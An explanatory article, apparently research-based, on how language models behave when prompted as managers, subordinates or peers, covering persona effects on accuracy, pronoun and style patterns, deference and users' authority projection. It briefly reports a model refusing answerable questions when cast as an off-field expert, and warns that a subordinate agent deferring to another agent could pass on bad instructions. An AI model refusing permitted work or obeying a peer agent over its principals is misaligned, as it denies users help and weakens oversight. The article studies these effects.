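# Language models in the role of boss, subordinate or peer, and whether they behave as people do

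## What does it mean to give a model a rank, and what would count as behaving like a person?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its makers first train it on a vast body of writing, then use a second stage, called post-training, to turn it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. Because a model's output depends on the text it receives, a few sentences at the start of that text can make the same model write as a manager, a trainee or a colleague of equal standing.

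Among people, rank affects which pronouns speakers choose, how readily they change their minds and how far they will go in following an order. Psychologists have measured these effects for decades, and computer scientists now run similar measurements on language models. Some want to know whether models can stand in for human subjects, an idea with its own problems. Others worry about software in which one model assigns work to several others, because a "subordinate" that defers too easily could pass on a bad instruction.

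### How a model gets its role

The text that a chat model receives usually begins with a system prompt, which holds standing instructions from the developer that the user normally never sees. The messages of the conversation follow. A role prompt is text, most often in the system prompt, that tells the model who it is. It can be very short. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the current guide for developers who use Claude, gives a one-sentence example that tells the model it is a coding assistant specialising in Python.

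The model doesn't remember its role from one reply to the next. By default, the developer's program resends the full conversation history with every request, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains. The model need not have written the earlier "assistant" messages in that history, so a researcher can write a history in which it has already given in to its boss and see what it does next. Recent Claude models also accept a new system instruction partway through a conversation, so an experimenter could promote a model cast as a trainee. In all these cases, the rank consists of some words in a text that grows as the conversation continues.

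To make a manager talk to an employee, an experimenter needs two agents, an agent being one running copy of a model with its own instructions. Each gets its own role prompt. Here is an invented pair, for illustration only:

> *Prompt for the first agent:* You are Dana, a warehouse manager. You are talking with Lee, an employee who reports to you. Agree on a date for the stock count.
>
> *Prompt for the second agent:* You are Lee, a warehouse employee. You are talking with Dana, the manager you report to. Agree on a date for the stock count.

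A program asks one agent for an opening line, then passes messages between that agent and a second one until they finish or reach a limit. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) used this method with fourteen pairs of jobs, including principal and teacher, and bishop and priest.

In this arrangement, Dana's opening line is Dana's own speech in one agent's history and somebody else's in the other's, and a transcript with one fixed set of labels blurs the difference. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, keep a neutral record of who said what and relabel it before each reply, so that every agent sees its own lines marked as "self" and the rest as "partner". To test the method, they asked the agent about a character's concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation and again at later turns. They converted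 each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and defined drift at turn *t* as 1 − cos(*E*₀, *E*ₜ), where *E*₀ and *E*ₜ are the vectors for the first and later answers. Drift is zero when the two vectors point the same way. Across 50 characters with three conversations each, relabelling reduced drift in all three models they tried.

Agents can also lose their roles. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had customer agents bargain with seller agents over hotel rooms, cars and supplies, and looked for cases where one agent dropped its identity and began to talk like its partner. An LLM judge (a language model that scores other models' conversations) found this in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the kind of deal. The judge agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time. The lapses typically came after seven or more turns,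 and customers lapsed more often than sellers. Explicit warnings in the prompt reduced the lapses but did not eliminate them. All the lapses counted came from conversations that still ended in a completed deal, so they could not be detected from the outcome alone.

This is a serious problem for research on rank. If Lee stops deferring to Dana by the fifteenth turn, Lee might have grown more confident, or the second agent might have stopped playing Lee. Some software tries to prevent such slips with rules, but the rules can themselves create a hierarchy. CAMEL-AI, an open-source project for pairs of agents in which one gives instructions and the other carries them out, includes the line "Never flip roles or instruct me" in its standard prompts. The line keeps the conversation orderly, but it also forbids the second agent to give the first one orders, so a researcher who then measured obedience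 would partly be measuring the effect of the prompt.

### Role, persona, status and power

Dana's role is warehouse manager. Dana's rank is that role's position relative to the other speaker's, so Dana is senior to Lee, junior to a regional director, and equal to the manager of the warehouse next door. A persona adds a fuller description to the role, with a background, traits, and perhaps a name and a hobby.

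Status and power are harder to keep apart, because in offices the same people usually have both. Status is the respect and presumed competence that others grant someone. Power is control over what happens to others, such as the right to decide, reward or punish. A celebrated retired surgeon visiting a hospital has high status there but no power, while a parking inspector has power but little status. In the invented prompts, "Dana has run warehouses for twenty years" would add status, and "Dana sets the date and writes Lee's annual review" would add power.

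The wording used to assign rank seems to matter a great deal. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) describes a pilot that gave agents different credentials and expertise, much as experiments with people do. The asymmetry between high and low status was 6%, which chance could easily explain (p = .23). The full experiment assigned hierarchical roles outright and stated whose "judgment takes precedence". The asymmetry rose to 35% (p < .001) in pairs running on the same model. The paper concludes that models respond mainly to procedural instructions and hardly at all to the social signals people use to infer status.

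That conclusion may be a little strong, since a pilot and a full experiment can differ in more than one sentence, but the underlying worry is a good one. Telling an agent that its partner's judgement takes precedence is close to telling it to defer, and an agent that then defers may be doing nothing more social than following an instruction. A bare title such as "manager" falls somewhere in between, since it implies both respect and authority without stating either.

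### Three experiments under one name

Studies of "how models respond to authority" use at least three set-ups, and their results don't transfer freely from one to another.

In an agent-to-agent conversation, models play both sides. The experimenter controls the whole setup and can run thousands of conversations, but each side reacts to the other, so it can be hard to tell from the results whether the employee was timid or the manager was overbearing.

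In a human-to-agent conversation, a person talks to a model that holds a rank. For example, Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* mentions that Meta is developing an AI version of its chief, Mark Zuckerberg, to deal with employees in his place. In these conversations, the behaviour being studied may be the person's, and the model's rank may carry real power.

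The simplest design is a single prompt that mentions someone's rank, for instance "My manager thinks the answer is B", followed by one reply. An experimenter can change "manager" to "intern" and hold everything else fixed, which isn't possible in a conversation. But a single reply doesn't show how the model would behave over a longer exchange. A model that switches to B after reading that sentence might still hold out against a manager who argues badly for ten turns, or it might give in sooner.

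### Like people as they are, or as they ought to be?

A descriptive norm is what people in a position usually do, and an injunctive norm is what people think someone in that position ought to do. The two often differ in hierarchies, where some common behaviour is behaviour that few companies would officially recommend. *Robot can reduce superior's dominance in group discussions with human social hierarchy* (2025) summarises observations of real meetings, in which superiors tended to take the floor while others were talking, and subordinates tended to hand the turn back or avoid speaking after a superior had spoken. It also describes the "hierarchical mum effect", the withholding of unwelcome information between subordinates and superiors.

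Suppose the agent playing Lee discovers damaged stock and doesn't report it. A real employee might do the same, so this behaviour would suit a course that trains new managers to draw out bad news. But a firm that had put an agent in charge of its actual stock records would want it to report the damage. Whether a departure from human behaviour counts as a failure therefore depends on what the agent is for, and "it behaves like a person" is ambiguous until someone says which norm they mean.

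Even where the descriptive norm is the right standard, a model can match it more or less closely. It helps to distinguish four grades of match, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose human employees hide a given kind of bad news from their manager 40% of the time, and from a colleague of equal rank 20% of the time.

A model matches people in *direction* if its junior agents also hide more from managers than from equals, however small the difference. This is a weak test, since an effect with a random direction would pass it half the time. The model matches in *size* if the gap is near 20 percentage points on the same measure. A gap of 2 points would have the right direction but little practical meaning, and a gap of 70 points would greatly exaggerate the human effect.

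The next grade is similar *variation between individuals*, and averages conceal it completely. Imagine that half of the human employees hide bad news 10% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, which gives the average of 40%. A hundred copies of one agent might instead all hide it with the same 40% probability. If each individual faces *n* occasions, the variance in the number of concealments is

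*n* p̄(1 − p̄) + *n*(*n* − 1) Var(*p*),

where p̄ is the average rate and Var(*p*) is the variance of the individual rates. With ten occasions each, the identical copies produce a variance of 2.4. The two kinds of human produce 10.5. Anyone who wanted to know how many employees never speak up would get a badly wrong answer from the copies, despite a perfect average.

The last grade is the same *response when conditions change*. If an anonymous reporting line halves the gap among people, it should roughly halve it among the agents too. Anyone who wants to test a policy on simulated staff before imposing it on real ones needs a model that meets this grade. It is also the one grade a model can't reach merely by repeating a famous result from its training text. A model might reach it without meeting every earlier grade, for example by exaggerating every gap but still responding correctly to the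 reporting line.

### What a role changes, and what it leaves alone

Role prompting began largely as an informal practice among users. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) cites a popular Reddit guide from June 2023 that recommended the formula "Act as a {role}". In January 2024 the news outlet The Markup described role prompting as standard advice and gave the example "You are a thoughtful manager". Vendors such as Anthropic also encouraged it. In guidance still online in November 2025, Anthropic promised "enhanced accuracy" from roles, and its examples included senior ones such as a chief financial officer and the general counsel of a Fortune 500 company. It now promises only more focused behaviour and tone.

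Mingqian Zheng, Jiaxin Pei and David Jurgens of the University of Michigan and their team tested 162 social roles, including "boss", on factual multiple-choice questions. Some prompts gave the model the role, and others told it that it was talking to someone in that role. The first version of the team's paper reported gains for some roles, but in the revised version, which covers four families of models and 2,410 questions, adding a role did not improve accuracy over having none. Roles from the question's own field did better than roles from other fields, but only by an estimated 0.004, less than half a percentage point.

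The team also calculated what accuracy would be if someone could pick the best role for each question with hindsight, and it rose considerably. But a gain would appear even if the roles had no effect, because the best of 162 attempts will beat the average attempt. Its methods for choosing a role in advance did little better than picking one at random, and the team concluded that the effect of each persona could be largely random.

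Newer tests mostly agree on factual accuracy. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 198 doctoral-level science questions and 300 other hard questions, asking each question 25 times with each prompt. On the science questions, no expert persona reliably helped any model. The only significant gain came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child, which the team treats as a quirk of that model. On the other set, expert personas gave modest gains for one of the six models. All six models are now old, but Lennart Meincke, a member of the team, told Knowledge at Wharton that personas matter less today than people assumed when language models first came out.

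*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that expert personas lowered accuracy in all four subject groups of its multiple-choice test but improved scores in five of eight categories of open-ended task, including writing and role-play. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared prompts on 1,140 open-ended questions. Expert roles did best on requests for advice and in fields such as medicine and psychology, while plain prompts did better on conceptual and explanatory questions in finance, law, science and technology. A role therefore changes the manner of an answer much more reliably than it adds knowledge.

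Basil and colleagues found that personas such as "layperson" and "toddler" often reduced accuracy, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash, when cast as an expert in the wrong field, refused to answer in about 10 of 25 trials on average, usually citing a lack of expertise. This complicates any experiment on rank, because "trainee" implies little knowledge as well as low rank. A trainee agent that gives way to its manager may be acting out ignorance rather than deferring.

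Incidental details can also affect results. Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran nine models on 27 tasks with personas that contained only a name or a favourite colour, neither relevant to the task. Performance fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst cases. An experimenter who always calls the manager Dana and the employee Lee can't know whether rank or name produced a difference. A tedious but simple remedy is to swap the names, use many pairs of names, and include a condition with no ranks.

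### Ranks that people give to assistants

Users also assign ranks to models outside experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Among other things, they looked for "authority projection", in which a user treats the assistant as a superior. Claude models did the screening and rating, and over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's.

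The scale has four levels. At "none", the user treats the assistant as a tool or a peer. At "mild", the user defers to it within some field, as in "you're the expert on this". At "moderate", the user regularly places the assistant's judgement above their own, and at "severe", the user submits to it outright. In the terms used above, users at the mild end give the assistant status, and users at the severe end give it power.

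Severe cases were rare. They occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000, but much less often than signs of severe personal vulnerability, which appeared in about one in 300. The team sorted 539 conversations by the kind of relationship the user had set up. Users most often treated the assistant as an expert or mentor, sometimes with a title such as "Sensei". Some addressed it as their owner or master and asked permission for everyday decisions. Smaller groups treated it as a divinity, or as a parent or partner with authority over them.

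Some of this was creative role-play, and a person who types "Master" in a game may still be using their own judgement. But among conversations that already carried some risk of misleading the user, those with stronger authority projection more often showed signs that the user had acted on a false belief or regretted following the assistant's lead. The data don't show whether the authority projection came before or after those actions and regrets.

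In the second most common arrangement, users placed themselves above the assistant, made it call them "Master" and scripted its obedience. Sharma and colleagues had designed their classifier to find people who look up to the assistant, and it flagged these conversations by mistake, so nobody knows how many more there are.

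## Do models in senior and junior roles talk as people of that rank do?

A speaker's rank shows in ordinary words such as "I" and "we". Psychologists have studied these two closely because a computer can count them easily and speakers seldom notice how often they use them. They are also useful for studying models, because few role prompts mention pronouns. An agent that defers to its manager may only be following its prompt, but if a manager agent said "we" as often as human managers do, assigning the role would have produced a behavior that nobody wrote into the prompt.

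### "I" and "we" among people

The usual benchmark is *Pronoun Use Reflects Standings in Social Hierarchies* (Graesser, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2014), which reported five studies of people talking and writing to each other. Higher-ranking people used "I" less and "we" more. The team's explanation is that people of high rank attend more to others, while people of low rank attend more to themselves. According to The American Scholar's *The Powerless I*, the pattern appeared in person and in print. It appeared when researchers assigned the status and when status arose naturally, as in real emails between a student and a professor.

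One of the five studies used 41 groups of four people, each with one leader. "I" words (including "me" and "my") made up 4.3% of the leaders' words and 5.6% of everyone else's, while "we" words made up 2.1% of the leaders' words and 1.6% of everyone else's. Leaders also talked more, averaging 1,077 words against the others' 645. The difference in their use of "you" was small enough to be chance (2.7% against 2.5%, p = .20), although The American Scholar lists "you" among the words that powerful people favour.

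The gaps in "I" and "we" were clearly significant, but all five studies came from one team. *The language of power* (Körner, Overbeck and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research on hierarchy and word choice and concluded that it offered "only initial evidence" of systematic differences. It also pointed out that most of this research equates power with formal position, although people in the same position can feel more or less powerful. A model that doesn't show the pronoun effect therefore fails to match a finding that is plausible but not firmly established.

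### Forty-one groups of agents

Deng and Mihalcea (2025), in *Are Human Interactions Replicable by Generative Agents?*, repeated the 41-group experiment with models in place of people. Each group had a leader and three subordinates, and the agents' genders and other details followed the statistics of the original sample. The agents had to rank proposals for improving a fictitious company's customer service. Each agent first made its own ranking, and then the four discussed the proposals for three rounds, speaking in a fixed order. All four agents' prompts gave the leader the authority to make the final decision.

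The pair tested 14 models, including three GPT models from OpenAI, three from Meta's Llama 3.1 family and seven from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. They gave each model four persona prompts from earlier research. One prompt listed the persona's name, age and some traits. Another told the model to copy the persona's writing style and choice of words, and the other two told it, in different wordings, to be the persona.

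Deng and Mihalcea found that the agents "barely" used pronouns as people do. Human leaders use "I" less and "we" more than their subordinates. Among the 56 combinations of model and prompt, leaders used "I" significantly less than subordinates in four and "we" significantly more in another four, but no combination showed both differences.

Many combinations produced the opposite. In all three Llama models, with all four prompts, leaders said "I" significantly more than subordinates. The largest of these gaps was 1.73 percentage points, compared with a human gap of 1.3 points in the other direction. This may happen because an agent that treats leadership as chairing a meeting keeps using "I" to announce what it is about to do. One GPT-4o leader, for example, wrote "I will start by sharing my initial thoughts". This explanation is only a guess from one example, and GPT-4o itself did not show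 the reversal.

Deng and Mihalcea then had each GPT-4o agent write a three-sentence plan before speaking and a three-sentence reflection after each round. This reversed the one result that GPT-4o had got right, although it should have helped if the simple agents had failed because they spoke without thinking. Without planning, GPT-4o leaders said "I" less than subordinates by 0.24 to 0.71 points, depending on the prompt, but with planning and reflection they said it more, by 0.44 to 0.70 points. Deng and Mihalcea suggest that explicit reasoning interferes with something that people do automatically. Another possible explanation is that an agent tends to announce a plan it has just written.

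They also tried simpler remedies. They replaced the names with "Name 1" and "Name 2", made the agents all women or all men, and finally asked leaders outright to say "we" more often and subordinates to say "I" more often. None of these changes produced the human pattern. The last failure is surprising, since the request is easy to carry out.

The transcripts show some of the difference between agents and people. In the human groups, somebody proposed a way to organise the ranking and the others answered "Yeah" or "Sounds good". The agents, whatever their rank, wrote paragraphs, thanked each other for excellent points and invited further views. They also spoke in a fixed order, so a leader couldn't take extra turns. GPT-4o leaders still spoke 15% to 38% more than their subordinates, compared with 67% more for human leaders.

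### Fourteen pairs of jobs

Vijjini and colleagues came to a more favourable conclusion. Each agent in their job pairs had a short persona from PersonaHub, a public collection of over 200,000 invented characters. One teacher, for example, taught history and sympathised with the Whig party. Each pair of jobs had about ten pairs of personas. To check that people would see a difference in rank, the team showed 50 pairs to three human judges, who saw a difference in 96.5% of cases on average.

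For the pronoun test, a Llama model invented an opening line and a task for each pair to work on together. Six models then played out the 576 conversations. In four of the six, the senior agent used "I" significantly less and "we" significantly more. The exceptions were a small Qwen model and one of Microsoft's Phi models.

The table below compares these results with the human ones and with GPT-4o's best result from Deng and Mihalcea. The figures are percentages of all the words each kind of speaker used. "Gap" shows how much higher or lower the senior speaker's rate was, relative to the junior speaker's. The "8B" or "70B" in a model's name is its approximate number of parameters, in billions.

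| Speakers | "I": senior | "I": junior | Gap | "We": senior | "We": junior | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in groups of four (Graesser and colleagues) | 4.30 | 5.60 | −23% | 2.10 | 1.60 | +31% |
| GPT-4o in groups of four, copy-the-style prompt (Deng and Mihalcea) | 1.11 | 1.82 | −39% | 3.09 | 2.95 | +5% (not significant) |
| GPT-4.1 in pairs (Vijjini and colleagues) | 1.66 | 2.32 | −28% | 3.66 | 2.94 | +24% |
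| GPT-5 in pairs | 0.77 | 1.15 | −33% | 3.71 | 3.15 | +18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B in pairs | 2.39 | 2.48 | −4% | 4.30 | 4.13 | +4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B in pairs | 2.02 | 2.08 | −3% | 4.07 | 3.91 | +4% |
| Phi in pairs | 0.36 | 0.35 | +3% (not significant) | 1.34 | 1.30 | +3% (not significant) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B in pairs | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0% | 0.79 | 0.80 | −1% (not significant) |

Four models in the pair experiment match people on *direction*, the weakest grade of match, but they differ on *size*. The two Llama models show gaps of 3% or 4%, while people show gaps of 23% and 31%. An effect that small may be real, but no reader of the transcripts would notice it, and a simulation that depended on it would contain almost no difference between the ranks.

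GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 do much better, at least in relative terms. In percentage points, GPT-5's gap for "we" (0.56) is close to the human gap (0.5), but its gap for "I" (0.38) is less than a third of the human gap (1.3).

The mismatch in overall rates is stranger. People of both ranks said "I" more than "we", while GPT-5 agents of both ranks said "we" far more than "I". Junior GPT-5 agents used "I" for 1.15% of their words and "we" for 3.15%. By the human figures, GPT-5 agents of both ranks sounded like leaders, and even the junior ones sounded more like leaders than the human leaders did.

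Some of this mismatch may come from differences between the experiments. The people spoke aloud in groups of four, while GPT-5 wrote to a single partner. Deng and Mihalcea's experiment copies the human task more closely, but GPT-4o still used "I" far less than people did. The counting method may also differ. In their figures, impersonal pronouns such as "it" and "that" make up about 10% of the human leaders' words and 0.8% of GPT-4o's. It is hard to write English with so few of these words, so the two figures probably come from different word lists. Comparing ranks within one experiment therefore gives safer evidence than comparing rates across two.

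Neither experiment can say anything about *variation between individuals*, because neither compares the spread among agents with the spread among people.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The two teams' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both teams found that a recent GPT model said "I" less in the senior role, and both found no consistent effect in Qwen 2.5 7B. They differ over whether GPT models also say "we" more when senior, and more sharply over Llama.

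A change of model could explain the first disagreement, since Deng and Mihalcea's newest model was GPT-4o and Vijjini and colleagues used its successors, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The second disagreement must come from some difference between the experiments, because both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B (the pair experiment used a compressed version of the 70B model). Llama leaders in groups of four said "I" more than their subordinates, by at least 0.42 points, while senior Llama agents in pairs said it less than their juniors, by 0.06 and 0.09 points.

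Sample size and statistics account for part of it. Take Llama 3.1 8B, whose "I" rates in pairs were 2.02% and 2.08%, with standard deviations of 1.06 and 1.14 across conversations. If the two speakers' rates were independent, the standard error of the gap over *n* conversations would be

√((1.06² + 1.14²) / *n*).

If the 576 conversations were divided equally among six models, each would have 96 and the standard error would be 0.16. If all 576 were for this one model, it would be 0.065. The gap of 0.06 is smaller than either, so it would not be significant in an ordinary test on two independent samples. The result presumably comes from a test that compares the two speakers within each conversation. Such a test is legitimate, and it is more sensitive because partners share a topic and often a style. The GPT results don't depend on which test is used. With 96 conversations, GPT-5's gap of 0.38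 in "I" is almost four standard errors.

Deng and Mihalcea used the less sensitive kind of test, a t-test on 41 values for leaders and 41 for non-leaders. They could easily have missed an effect as small as Llama's in the pair experiment. But they found a large effect in the opposite direction in Llama, which a lack of sensitivity cannot explain.

The wording of the prompt probably matters more. With the identity-card prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B's leaders said "I" 0.93 points less than subordinates, which is fairly close to the human gap. With the prompt to copy a persona's style, they said it 0.79 points more. Changing the wording alone moved the effect by 1.7 points, so changing the wording, task and group size together could easily reverse it. Mistakes in the tables may make such comparisons slightly less reliable. For the one Mistral model in the experiment, all eight figures are identical to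 the last digit for two different prompts, which looks like a copying error.

The difference between a group and a pair may also matter. A leader of three others has to open the meeting, call on people and sum up, while a head chef discussing a menu with a sous chef has less of this to do. Human leaders of groups also run meetings and still say "I" less, but agents may chair more stiffly than people do, especially when the speaking order is fixed.

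The pair experiment tests rank and occupation together, whereas everybody in Deng and Mihalcea's groups had the same task and only the rank differed. A principal and a teacher differ in their daily work as well as their rank. In one of the published conversations, the teacher offers to gather primary sources while the principal arranges the meetings. If junior jobs contain more of the hands-on work, junior agents will say "I'll do that" more often, and the pronoun effect will partly reflect who does the work. The same may be true of real offices, but this difference in jobs could make the results from the pairs look more human.

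A test by Vijjini and colleagues also hints that the surrounding conversation matters. They replaced the synthetic opening with nine turns from a collection of everyday human dialogues and had Llama 3.1 8B continue for eight more. The gap in the use of "I" grew about fivefold, from 0.06 points to 0.31, though the team describes this as little impact. The gap in "we" rose only slightly, from 0.16 to 0.20.

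On balance, the evidence supports a pronoun effect in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 when they play pairs of familiar jobs, but not in Llama 3.1 or in language models generally. To separate the remaining explanations, a study would have to run the same models through both designs, with only a rank in one and a job in the other. It would also need to include newer models, since GPT-5 is more than a year old.

### Stating the pattern without showing it

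The models that failed may never have learned the human pattern. To check this, Deng and Mihalcea asked each model directly who uses a given type of pronoun more often, with three possible answers: leader, subordinate or equal. They asked six times, with the answers in a different order each time, because models sometimes favour an option for its position. Random guessing would get two of the six right on average.

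When asked about the use of "I", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B each answered correctly all six times, but their agents did not show the human pattern with any of the four prompts. Deng and Mihalcea conclude that a model can correctly describe how leaders and subordinates talk and still not talk that way.

The conclusion is probably right, but these two models are weaker examples than they seem. Llama 3.1 70B got none of the six questions about "we" right. A model that answered "subordinate" every time, whatever the pronoun, would get the same scores. To show that it can state the pattern, a model should do well on both kinds of question, and only three did: GPT-4o (five and five), Qwen 2.5 7B (five and five) and Qwen 2.5 14B (five and six). GPT-4o showed the "I" half of the pattern with three of the four prompts and the "we" half with none. The 7B model showed each half once, with different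 prompts. The 14B model, which gave the best answers of all 14 models, never showed either half.

GPT-4 showed the opposite mismatch. It got only three of six right for "we", little better than guessing, but its leaders said "we" significantly more with three of the four prompts. So being able to state the pattern was neither necessary nor sufficient for producing it.

People are usually in GPT-4's position. Few managers could say how often they use "we", and Deng and Mihalcea argue that nobody can control it for long. Talking like a boss and describing how bosses talk are separate skills in people, and they seem to be separate in models too. So for anyone who wants to use simulated staff, a model's answers to a few quick questions about hierarchy are poor evidence of how its agents will speak.

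### How people echo each other

Unlike pronoun use, which reflects each speaker's own habits, language coordination is a speaker's response to how another person talks. If Dana uses many prepositions, Lee may start to use more of them too, usually without either of them noticing.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Echoes of Power*, looked for this in about 240,000 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,000 exchanges between lawyers and Justices at the US Supreme Court. They measured it with eight classes of small words: articles, auxiliary verbs, conjunctions, common adverbs, impersonal pronouns, personal pronouns, prepositions and quantifiers such as "many". These words vary little with the topic, so the same method works in both settings.

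For each class, they asked how much a speaker's use of it raised the chance that the partner's very next reply would contain it too:

coordination = P(reply contains the class, given that the previous line did) − P(reply contains the class).

Suppose 60% of Lee's replies to Dana contain a quantifier, rising to 66% when the line he is replying to contains one. Lee's coordination towards Dana on quantifiers is then 0.06. Dana's coordination towards Lee is calculated separately and can be quite different.

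At the Supreme Court, lawyers coordinated more towards Justices than Justices did towards lawyers. Lawyers also coordinated more towards the Chief Justice than towards the other Justices, and more towards Justices who later voted against them than towards those who voted for them. The last finding suggests that need matters as well as rank, since a lawyer has most to gain from persuading a hostile judge.

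On Wikipedia, editors coordinated more towards administrators, who have special powers such as blocking other users, as the theory predicts. But administrators also coordinated more towards others than ordinary editors did, which is the opposite of what it predicts. Wikipedia records the date of every promotion, so the team could compare how people behaved before and after becoming administrators. Future administrators had already coordinated unusually heavily before promotion, and they coordinated less afterwards, while other editors began to coordinate more with them. Comparing people of different rank had therefore mixed up the effect of the position with the sort of person who gets it.

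These effects are subtle. The team trained a program to tell from coordination alone which of two speakers had the higher status. It was right 57% of the time when trained on the court and tested on pairs of Wikipedia editors, and 55% of the time when trained on the editors and tested on the court. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

They may also be partly due to utterance length rather than power. Xu, Cole and Reitter (2018), in *Not that much power*, re-examined the link between power and this kind of alignment in two datasets and found that the effect of power disappeared or reversed once they accounted for simple features such as the length of each utterance. A long reply is more likely than a short one to contain an article or a preposition, whether or not the speaker is echoing anyone. If lawyers give longer answers than Justices, for example, length may explain some of their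 apparent deference. The human benchmark for coordination is therefore less reliable than the one for pronouns.

### A score from 0 to 8

Vijjini and colleagues used the same eight classes of words but measured how often speakers used each class, instead of whether each reply echoed the line before it. They had agents with the same job talk among themselves, teachers with teachers and principals with principals, to find each job's normal rate for each class. Then they looked at conversations between teachers and principals. A speaker coordinates on a class if their rate is closer to the normal rate for their partner's job than to the normal rate for their own. The score is the number of classes, from 0 to 8, on which the speaker coordinates.

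Here are three classes with invented numbers for Dana, the warehouse manager, and Lee, her employee:

| Word class | Managers' norm | Employees' norm | Dana with Lee | Lee with Dana | Who scores a point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 6% | 8% | 7.5% | 6.5% | Both |
| Prepositions | 12% | 10% | 11.6% | 10.8% | Neither |
| Personal pronouns | 9% | 13% | 12% | 12% | Dana only |

The score is an odd measure of convergence, because Dana and Lee both get a point only if they pass each other, as they do with articles. Dana must end up on the employees' side of the halfway point and Lee on the managers' side. With prepositions, they have moved towards each other, but neither gets a point because neither has passed the halfway point of 11%. With personal pronouns, they have converged completely, at 12%, but only Dana gets a point because 12% is nearer to the employees' norm.

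The published scores are hard to interpret because they are averages over 1,270 conversations, including those between agents with the same job. GPT-4.1 scored 4.0 in the junior role and 3.9 in the senior role, and GPT-5 scored 4.2 and 4.0. Vijjini and colleagues see these scores as evidence of weak coordination and suggest that training the models to be concise, neutral assistants may have suppressed it.

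But an average of 4 out of 8 is also what chance would give. If each speaker fell at random on one side or the other of each halfway point, the standard deviation would be √(8 × ½ × ½), or about 1.4, and the reported standard deviations for the GPT models run from 1.3 to 1.8. Scores would look random in this way if the models wrote principals and teachers in nearly the same style, because the two norms would then be close together and small fluctuations would decide which was nearer. Deng and Mihalcea's remark that GPT-4o's leaders and subordinates sounded much alike is consistent with this explanation.

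The GPT result, an average of 4, could reflect either no coordination or perfect coordination, and the score alone can't distinguish them. If two speakers converged completely on all eight classes, exactly one of them would get the point for each class (barring ties), so their scores would add up to 8. Each would average 4 if neither tended to shift more than the other. Speakers who firmly kept their own distinct habits would score close to 0.

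The other four models scored much higher. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 7.1 in the junior role and 6.7 in the senior role, and Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 7.1 and 7.0. Chance doesn't explain scores this high. Vijjini and colleagues call the result mutual coordination, but their definition implies that the two agents swapped styles. If one speaker scores *a* and the other *b* out of eight classes, both must have scored on at least *a* + *b* − 8 of the same classes. For the Qwen model that is about six classes on which the senior agent would have talked more like juniors, while the junior agent talked more like seniors.

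They may have done so. A model might write a principal as folksy when addressing a teacher, and a teacher as formal when addressing a principal. The agents may also have slipped out of their roles, as Shekkizhar and colleagues' bargainers did, and a program that attached the wrong speaker's name to some lines would have a similar effect. Or the calculation may simply have differed from the stated definition. Elsewhere, the team describes coordination as moving closer to the partner's usage, without mentioning the norm for the partner's job. If the program compared each speaker with the partner's actual words in the same conversation, both could score 7 just by converging. The team has published the conversations, so anyone could check.

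Whatever the scores mean, they show no reliable effect of rank. In the four high-scoring models, the junior agent scored 0.1 to 0.7 of a point higher than the senior one, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The junior agent scored at least slightly higher in all six models, which is a faint hint that AI subordinates copy their bosses' style, but the data don't establish it. If rank had no effect and the models were independent tests, all six differences would point the same way only about 3% of the time. However, the models played the same jobs, so they are not independent tests.

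The scores also can't be compared in size with the human results. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues measured whether someone's very next reply changes in response to a partner's line, not whether they use more articles overall with that partner. An agent could match its partner's overall rate without responding to any particular line, for instance because the topic calls for many articles. Applying the original formula to the published conversations, with a correction for length, would give a fairer comparison.

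The Wikipedia promotions could be the basis for a harder test, one of the fourth grade of match (the same *response when conditions change*). After editors became administrators, they coordinated less with others, and others coordinated more with them, with the biggest shift in the second month. An experimenter could promote an agent halfway through a conversation while keeping its name, persona and task the same. If its habits then shifted as the new administrators' did, neither its task nor its persona could explain the change.

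## Do models give way to seniors more than to equals?

Who backs down in a disagreement is a plainer sign of rank than pronouns or prepositions. Deference here means changing one's judgement towards somebody else's. Experiments on it are easy to misread, because when a junior agent backs down more often than a senior one, the junior may be unusually compliant or the senior may be unusually stubborn. Only a comparison with a pair of equals can distinguish these explanations, and not every experiment includes that comparison.

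### Airmen and rectangles

Sociologists developed expectation states theory to explain why lasting inequalities form in small groups with a shared task. Even when the members start as equals, some soon talk more and win more arguments. These inequalities also tend to follow outside differences such as occupation, gender or race, which may have nothing to do with the task. According to the theory, members use whatever they know about each other to form expectations about how useful each person's contributions will be. When they expect a lot from someone, they give that person more chances to speak and judge what they say more kindly. That person ends up with more influence, which seems to confirm the expectations.

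Joseph Berger, Bernard Cohen and Morris Zelditch published the classic test in 1972, with pairs of enlisted Air Force personnel. The researchers seated the partners apart and told each that the other held a different rank. Both then judged whether each of a series of rectangles contained more black or more white. The areas were so nearly equal that either answer was about equally likely. Each person chose, learned the partner's choice and chose again. The researchers told them that taking advice was legitimate and that a correct final answer mattered more than a consistent one, so that nobody would be embarrassed to switch.

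The study measured how often people kept their first choice after a disagreement with a partner. They deferred more when they believed the partner was their superior. Military rank has no bearing on how well someone compares black and white areas, so the participants were deferring to prestige from an unrelated field.

### Two copies and a film review

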